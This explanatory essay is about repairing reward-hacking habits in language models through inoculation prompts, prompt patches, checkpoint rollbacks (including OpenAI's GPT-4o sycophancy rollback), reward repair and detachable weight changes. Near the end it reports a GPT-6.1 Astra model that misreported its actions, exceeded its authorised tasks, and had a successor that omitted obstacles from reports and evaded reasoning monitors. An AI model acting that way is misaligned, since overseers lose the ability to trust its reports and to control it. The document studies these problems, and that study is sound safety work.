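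In a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an exploit. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. When inoculation prompts asked for such programs during training, the model exploited the test less and solved more problems correctly than after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four prompts, it was better at programming than the original model, although every training example was an exploit. It had probably learned Python syntax and instruction-following from those examples.

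Choosing the prompt is difficult. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicited the behaviour more strongly before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the Qwen coding experiment, none of the prompts elicited any exploits before training, yet they still worked. Weaker training pressure toward the exploit can't explain that result, because *P* was close to zero with or without the request. The model may also have learned during training to associate the exploit with the request.

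Small changes in wording also matter. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment from a model before training, perhaps because the model refuses. The researchers generated ten versions of one prompt and picked the best, which asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

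The prompt must also describe the specific behaviour it is meant to prevent. Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets, one of which consisted of reward hacks, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated broad misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour in each dataset, even without the prompt. A company that used this line in version B might therefore get an assistant that is well-meaning but still falsely promises refunds by Friday. To inoculate against these promises, the company would have to ask for them in the prompt, so someone would need to know about them before training.

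This may help explain why some exploits stay tied to a prompt and others spread. In *Countdown-Code*, a sentence pointing towards the loophole stayed in the prompt throughout RL, and the exploit almost disappeared without it. That sentence may have acted as an accidental inoculation. The Nerdy prompt, as far as OpenAI quotes it, asked for playfulness but not for goblins, so it accounted for only part of the behavior the reward reinforced. This is a guess based on different models and tasks, but training under two prompts, only one of which names the exploit, could test it.

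The experiments in both papers used only SFT. Tan and colleagues cite work in which similar prompts reduced exploitation under RL, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation in its production RL. Inoculation is a way to prevent a habit in the weights from becoming general, and neither paper uses it to repair a model that already has such a habit.

### Whether the habit can be called back

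After inoculation, a prompt can still elicit the behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen models on bad medical, legal, financial, security and sports advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt in every example. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored.

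Some of that 48.1% may be simple obedience, since the prompt tells the model to be evil. Prompts that ask for nothing bad provide stronger evidence. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found similar results with three datasets: inoculation removed the misalignment that appeared by default, but harmless system prompts could bring it back if they resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if they had the opposite meaning. Training the models on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning reduced this hidden misalignment but did not eliminate it. RL also trains a model on its own outputs, so an inoculated RL run might leave less hidden misalignment than these SFT experiments suggest.

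An engineer can't easily tell from reading a prompt whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues tested a range of system prompts and compared two predictors of their effect. The first was the similarity between the prompt's text and the inoculation prompt. The second was the similarity between the model's hidden state just before it began to reply and the average hidden state in the inoculated training examples. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and the rate at which the unwanted behaviour returned. A correlation of 1 means that both put the prompts in exactly the same order.

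| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures are less surprising given that some of the test prompts for capitals told the model *not* to use them. Such a prompt resembles the inoculation prompt in wording but has the opposite effect.

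This could become a useful check because a developer could screen thousands of prompts without generating any replies, but they would need the weights and would have to know the inoculation prompt. Kwon and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that similar hidden states cause the behaviour to return. They tested two behaviours in one family of models.

An inoculated exploit is therefore somewhat like a backdoor triggered by a loosely defined family of prompts. This is much better than an exploit that appears in every conversation, but inoculation does not remove the exploit. Tan and colleagues distinguish inoculation from unlearning because unwanted knowledge or tendencies may still leak into the model.

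### Prompts as patches

When GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins appeared in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against them to the developer prompt, the text that Codex gives the model before the user's request. Retraining GPT-5.5 would have taken far longer. In 2025, OpenAI had also changed GPT-4o's system prompt to limit its flattery before restoring an earlier version of the model.

A patch to a prompt is as easy to remove as it is to add. For users who wanted the goblins back, OpenAI published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from Codex's instructions and starts the program with the rest. This works because the patch left the weights unchanged. The support company could lose its own patch, "say so when you are unsure", by accident, for example if another team calls the same model with a different prompt.

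OpenAI doesn't report goblin rates with and without the instruction, but Wichers and colleagues made that comparison for other habits. As a baseline for inoculation, they fine-tuned models on the bad examples as usual and added a corrective instruction, such as a request for a general solution, only at test time. Every inoculation prompt in the Qwen coding experiment worked better than the corrective instruction. In the sycophancy experiment, the best of seven corrective instructions reduced sycophancy only slightly. However, these were old models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would probably follow such an instruction much more reliably.

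A patch might also bring out the exploit it forbids in an inoculated model. If "You write secure code" can bring out misalignment, then "never promise a date you cannot confirm" might, in principle, bring out false promises in an assistant that the company had inoculated by requesting them during training. No one has shown this for a reward-learned exploit, but measuring the exploit rate with and without the patch would be an easy check.

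Continuing RL against the same flawed reward is a harder test of a patch. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials. Each model argued from a fixed list of evidence over three rounds, and another language model played the juror. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated belief that the defendant was guilty, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

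With a juror who was hard to persuade, 100 steps of RL raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The number of claims based on invented evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The reward measured persuasion, and fabrication was one of the strategies most strongly associated with it.

Wei and colleagues then added guidance to the prompt, defining 31 acceptable strategies and 11 misaligned ones, including false information, threats and impersonating an authority. Before any RL, this lowered the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. During RL, the models quickly returned to the misaligned strategies. They identified the prohibited strategies in their written reasoning but used them anyway.

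The earlier formula for RL helps explain why such a modest reduction does not last. When an exploit is rare, the number of steps before it becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/*P*, so lowering *P* by 13.8% delays it by only about 16%. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the misaligned strategies in these trials were not rare, but the guidance did not change which behavior was rewarded.

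Fine-tuning the models on clean arguments before RL helped more at first. When the arguments came from GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model used 45.1% fewer misaligned strategies before RL began. This advantage also shrank during RL, but these models stayed better behaved than those without the fine-tuning.

Changing the reward had a larger effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for every kind of misaligned strategy that a judge found in a trial, so a strategy was worth using only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. After 200 steps with this penalty and the guidance, the models used over 55% fewer misaligned strategies. But their belief shifts improved by only about 27%, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one when the reward was for persuasion alone. Some of the lost persuasion must have come from the fabrications, so not all of it was worth keeping.

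These prompts were present while the habit was forming, so the study tested prevention. A patch that the company adds after it stops training against the flawed judge may work better, because training no longer rewards the habit.

The company could also try to move the patch into the weights. It would generate replies with "say so when you are unsure" in the prompt, then fine-tune the model on those replies with the line removed. Azarbal and colleagues used the same procedure, but with a bad instruction instead of a good one. A commenter on their post notes that developers already use this technique to make a model perform as well without a special prompt as with it. The commenter had never seen anyone try it on a trait such as not exploiting rewards. The company would have to test the fine-tuned model without the line in the prompt.

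## Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who cannot train a habit out of a model can sometimes go back to older weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too agreeable. The company changed the system prompt first and the weights a day later, so the incident allows a rough comparison of how long each change takes.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

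| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored early use, and by Sunday judged the behaviour unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version of the model |
| About 24 hours later | Finished restoring it |

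The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI finished restoring the earlier weights perhaps a day and a half after it changed the prompt. Noticing the problem took longer than either repair. OpenAI says the rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable while it switched versions. None of that time went to training. The prompt change was faster, but it only patched the faulty model. OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm but gives no measurements.

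The incident also shows how readable text can mislead someone looking for a cause. When the prompt change went out, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had "found an antidote". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the two prompts. The old one told the model to try to match the user's vibe, and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction was not the cause, though it had looked like an obvious one. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer than the flattery had been a problem.

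An engineer can avoid this mistake by running both prompts on both sets of weights. If the old prompt causes flattery only with the new weights, the update must have contributed to the flattery, even if a new prompt can hide it.

OpenAI could roll the model back because the previous version still existed and had been serving the same users a few days earlier. OpenAI also knew which version to restore, because the behaviour had changed with a dated release. The restored version may still have been sycophantic. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it describes the restored model only as more balanced. In the earlier notation, the rollback returned the exploit rate to *h*₀, which may have been well above zero.

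OpenAI rolled back the whole update, which combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A selective repair would have required finding which combination of changes was responsible, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes might have contributed.

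It is hard to say how much of value was lost in the rollback. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. But people may like a model partly because it flatters them, so the exploit itself could have improved those results. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

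Restoring earlier weights also doesn't remove text that the faulty model produced. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence of a broad effect. If the faulty model had saved a flattering note about someone, the restored model could still have read it.

### What a rollback requires

The GPT-4o case met four conditions that other cases may not. The company must have kept a checkpoint from before the exploit began, and it must know roughly when that was to identify the right checkpoint. The data and reward used to train that checkpoint must also be free of the fault. The company must also be able to do without whatever the model learned afterwards.

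The first condition can fail because checkpoints are large and companies routinely delete old ones. If a company keeps only the last three, all of them may contain the exploit. To resume training rather than just run the old model, the company also needs the optimiser's internal state and a record of which data the run had already used. Without these, it can still train from the old weights, but the new run will differ from a continuation of the old one.

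The third condition can fail even when the checkpoint was saved before anyone noticed the exploit. This may have happened with GPT-5.5, whose fine-tuning data contained creature words from earlier models. If the support company had fine-tuned its starting model on old replies that promised refunds by Friday, every checkpoint of the later RL run would be somewhat influenced by those replies.

### How much training to repeat

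Suppose the RL run in version B of the support assistant lasted 1,000 steps and the company saved a checkpoint every 100. Its tests first detected an exploit at step 600. Nobody is sure that the obvious checkpoint to return to, step 500, is clean, so the amount of training to repeat depends on when the company assumes the exploit began.

| Assumption | Checkpoint to restore | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
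| The exploit began after step 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Step 500 is affected and step 400 is clean | 400 | 600 |
| The exploit began between steps 200 and 300 | 200 | 800 |
| Nothing from this run can be trusted | 0 | 1,000 |
| The starting model is also affected | None from this run | 1,000, plus the work of rebuilding the starting model |

If checkpoints were saved less often, rejecting a doubtful one would require repeating more training. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, rejecting step 500 would mean returning to step 250 and repeating 750 steps instead of 600.

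Training usually begins to favour an exploit before a test first detects it. In the simple RL model from earlier, 1/*P* falls by about the same amount at every step while the exploit rate *P* is small. Suppose *P* was 1% at the start and 10% at step 600. Then 1/*P* fell from 100 to 10, or 0.15 per step. At step 500 it was 25, so the exploit rate was already 4%. At step 400 the rate was 2.5%.

If the company had tested only 20 replies at each checkpoint, it would have had a 44% chance of seeing no exploit at step 500. With 100 replies, the chance would have been under 2%. Now that the company knows what to look for, it should test the stored checkpoints again with many more messages before repeating any training, because testing takes far less compute than retraining.

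In this model, no checkpoint after step 0 is completely free of the exploit, because the flawed judge rewarded it from the first step. The company has to decide how much of it to accept. A 4% rate might be tolerable if the next run will reduce it, but not if the company plans to deploy the checkpoint as is.

Sometimes the doubt remains after testing. Let *p* be the probability that step 500 is clean enough, and suppose that step 400 certainly is. If the company restarts from step 500 and discovers only at the end that the choice was wrong, it must then repeat 600 steps from step 400. The expected cost is

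500 + 600(1 − *p*).

Going straight to step 400 costs 600, so restarting from step 500 is cheaper on average only if *p* is above about 83%. Checking the new run after 100 steps changes the calculation. A wrong choice then wastes 100 steps instead of 500, and the expected cost is

500*p* + 700(1 − *p*) = 700 − 200*p*,

which is below 600 whenever *p* is above 50%. An early check makes it reasonable to gamble on a later checkpoint.

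The company could also deploy the checkpoint from step 500 without any retraining, which would lose the progress from the last 500 steps. OpenAI did the equivalent when it went back to an older version of GPT-4o.

### Restarting under the same reward

If the company restores step 500 without changing the judge, the exploit will probably come back. With the same random choices, the same data and deterministic software, the new run would repeat the old one exactly. With different random choices, the replies would differ, but exploiting the judge would still receive more reward than answering honestly, so RL would still make the exploit more likely.

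In the example, 1/*P* is 25 at step 500 and falls by 0.15 per step, so the exploit rate would reach 10% again after about 100 steps. This would take about 200 steps from step 400 and 600 from step 0, though chance strongly affects the timing in real runs, as the earlier experiments showed. An older checkpoint therefore gives the company more time to notice the exploit, but training still moves toward it.

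OpenAI treated fixing the reward as a separate task from rolling back the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the rollback, the company says it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and was revising how it collected feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. It also planned to change its training techniques and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and later added that it was building tests for sycophancy into its release process. Without such changes, the next update could have produced the same behaviour even from good starting weights.

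### Training again on a repaired reward

To repair a reward, the developer must find where it is wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes comparing a policy that exploits the reward with a reference policy that does not. In its traffic simulation, the faulty reward was the vehicles' average speed. The trained policy raised the average by having self-driving cars block the on-ramp, so that slower traffic could not join the motorway. Comparing this policy with ordinary driving exposes the fault.

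The method keeps the original reward *r* and learns a correction *g*, and the next policy trains on *r* + *g*. A comparison can show that the reward ranks two outcomes wrongly, but not which score is wrong. When the support company's judge gives 9 to the false promise and 6 to the honest range of dates, the company could lower the 9 or raise the 6. The method favors lowering the worse outcome's score by penalizing changes to the better outcome's score. It also penalizes changes to either score in pairs that the reward already ranks correctly.

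Lowering scores is preferable to raising them because raising the 6 might teach the judge to overvalue the phrase "three to ten days", which the assistant could then exploit. Similarly, when the researchers removed the two penalties, the corrected rewards overvalued poor actions by the reference policy, and the results became worse and less stable in all four simulated environments.

The repaired rewards reliably trained new policies with different random seeds, which is the most relevant finding for a restart. The exception was the decline under longer training in the glucose simulation, mentioned earlier.

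The reference policy did not have to be good, since the method matched or beat every alternative even when the reference was randomly initialised. The support company could use the checkpoint from before the RL run as its reference, which is a reason to keep that checkpoint even if nobody intends to deploy it again. People would compare the checkpoint's replies with the overconfident assistant's, and the company would correct the judge wherever it did not match their judgments.

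A proof also shows that once the repaired reward stops changing the resulting policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of every relevant pair of outcomes. Even then, it would guarantee the support company only an assistant no worse than the one it had before RL. The experiments are more encouraging, since the repaired policies outperformed their references in every case, but the comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, which a company that needs a judge does not have.

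In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen language model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The score given by the reward model rose throughout 200 steps of RL, but the counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start.

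Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model with examples of the behaviours it had encouraged. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the training replies. Each pair contained two replies to the same message: a preferred reply that showed none of the listed behaviours and scored highly on the original reward model, and a rejected reply that showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

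During RL against the new reward model, the reward score again kept rising while the MindEval score rose and then fell. The counsellor mostly exploited different behaviours this time, so the repair had apparently reduced many of the old incentives but left others. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, since the old reward model agreed with the test preferences 78.48% of the time and the new one 78.61%.

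This result comes from one task and one proprietary reward model, and MindEval is only a proxy for good counselling. The repair also had only one round, whereas the reward-repair method above collects new comparisons each time it trains a policy on the corrected reward. The two results are compatible if repairs tend to need several rounds. For the support company, a rollback would then take more training than the earlier table suggests. Three rounds from step 500 would take 1,500 steps, more than the whole original run.

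### Correcting the reward without restarting

Baldo and colleagues' main proposal, Dynalize, penalises undesirable habits during training instead of returning to an earlier checkpoint. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A judge then checks every new reply against the list, and each match lowers the reply's score by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.80 at the end.

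The penalties in this run arrived after some habits had already formed, so the run also shows part of the recovery curve that was missing from the earlier experiments. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common, just as they had without Dynalize, until a penalty covered them. Several habits that were common when the second model detected them became much rarer once the reward penalized them. The most common ones never quite disappeared, as the simple RL model would predict.

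Rarer habits vanished within a few steps, and Dynalize dropped their penalties, as it does when no reply in a training step shows the habit. Each step has 512 replies, so if replies were independent, a habit that appears in 0.1% of them would be absent from a given step about 60% of the time. A dropped penalty is therefore weak evidence that the habit is gone, but the second model can add a new penalty if the habit returns.

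Correcting the reward in the middle of a run avoids repeating steps and keeps whatever the model has learned. It works best when someone notices the exploit early. A company that discovers at step 1,000 that its judge has been flawed since the beginning must weigh the steps saved by continuing against the chance that further training will leave some of the exploit in place.

### Weight changes that can be detached

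A company can prepare for a rollback by keeping some of its weight changes separate. The simplest way is to freeze the original weights and train only an adapter, as the unlearning method BLADE does. For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter learns two thin matrices *A* and *B*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If the smaller dimension of *A* and *B* is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*. The company can keep hundreds of versions of the adapter, and switching one off restores the original model exactly.

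An adapter makes it easy to restore the original model exactly, but it does not by itself help the company remove one learned behavior and keep another. If the support company trains one adapter with the flawed judge, that adapter will contain both the lookups and the false certainty. The company could instead train two adapters, one for lookups, using a reliable test of whether the assistant consulted the order, and one for conversational style, using the judge. It could then discard the second and keep the first. But if either adapter was trained with the other attached, the two may depend on each other. The company would have to test the remaining adapter alone, just as it must test a prompt after deleting a line.

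Another way is to store the difference between the weights before and after a training run, Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, and subtract it later. If the model hasn't been trained further, this restores the original weights, apart from rounding errors. But developers usually subtract Δ because they want to keep later training, and in that case the subtraction no longer undoes the run exactly.

A simple calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose the later training has a quadratic loss, and consider one direction in weight space. Each later step shrinks the displacement left by the first run by a constant factor, so that after *n* steps a share *s* of it remains. Subtracting the stored Δ removes the whole original displacement, and leaves

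*s*Δ − Δ = −(1 − *s*)Δ.

The subtraction is exact in a direction that the later training did not affect, where *s* is 1. If the later training had already undone 80% of the change, *s* is 0.2 and the subtraction overshoots by 80% of Δ. For example, if ordinary updates had already removed most of an assistant's overconfidence, the subtraction might make it too hesitant. The company could subtract a smaller multiple of Δ, but *s* differs between directions, so no single multiple would be right for all of them.

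In the 1,000-step example, subtracting only the changes between steps 500 and 600 would probably leave much of the exploit in place, because training kept rewarding it after step 600.

A more ambitious approach, gradient routing, tries to confine the unwanted behaviour to a set of model parameters reserved in advance. The developer arranges the updates so that training examples flagged as bad change only the reserved parameters, then deletes those parameters after training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies this method to exploits in the setting described earlier, where a monitor could detect only some of them.

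Exploits that nobody flags could still change the rest of the model. The effect may be limited, because once the reserved parameters make the model exploit readily, further examples of the exploit change the weights less. This reasoning applies only if the flagged and unflagged exploits are similar. The same argument may explain inoculation prompting, with the prompt in place of the reserved parameters.

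Deleting the reserved parameters can also reveal that the model never learned to do the task honestly. During RL, the complete model gets its reward by exploiting, so it may rarely practise anything else. Wu and Tang's Phi model, for example, could solve hardly any problems once the tests were locked. Even cleanly removing the exploit from such a model would leave little useful ability, and the company would still have to repeat the training.

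### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, but before the model had reached any users. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

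According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the update also reduced "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Persistence is useful for difficult tasks but harmful when the obstacle is a missing permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, and the same training could plausibly have produced both results. However, none of these reports traces the behaviour to a flaw in a reward, so it is unclear whether it was an exploit in the sense used here.

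OpenAI did not have to roll back its service when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra was still in use. It gave up the gain in persistence for the time being, along with some of the training it had paid for. It is uncertain how much of that training it discarded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the "base architecture" and run more RL on it for later GPT-6 models.

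That phrase could describe two quite different repairs. OpenAI may have gone back to the base model from before the RL that produced GPT-6.1 Astra. This would be a partial rollback, keeping the most expensive part of the training and restarting from a point before the RL could have taught the unwanted behaviour. Or OpenAI may have continued from the finished weights and tried to train the behaviour out, which would carry all the risks of incomplete removal.

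OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work but doesn't specify which base it uses. The timing doesn't settle that question either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after a pause over a separate incident. That left nearly seven weeks for more RL on an existing base, but OpenAI may have trained much of the new model earlier.

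The successor's system card, OpenAI's published account of its safety tests, suggests that one of the two problems had not entirely gone away. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to describe its actions accurately. The problem could have survived in shared weights, or training with a similar reward could have produced it again. Comparing two released models cannot show which explanation is right. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning, so the test results may be less reliable than before.

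### Copies that a developer cannot recall

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o for everyone because its customers used the model through OpenAI's own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download has no such control. If the support company had released version B's weights, returning to an earlier checkpoint would change only the copies the company runs. Other people could keep using the overconfident version and might never hear about the problem.

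The company could publish corrected weights, or an adapter that reduces the false promises, but it could not make anyone install them. Some downloaders would have trained the faulty weights further for their own purposes. To adopt the correction, they would have to repeat that training on the new weights, or add the saved weight changes from that training to the new weights and test the result. A developer cannot recall copies of a published prompt either, but someone who learns that their copy contains a bad line can delete that line without retraining anything.
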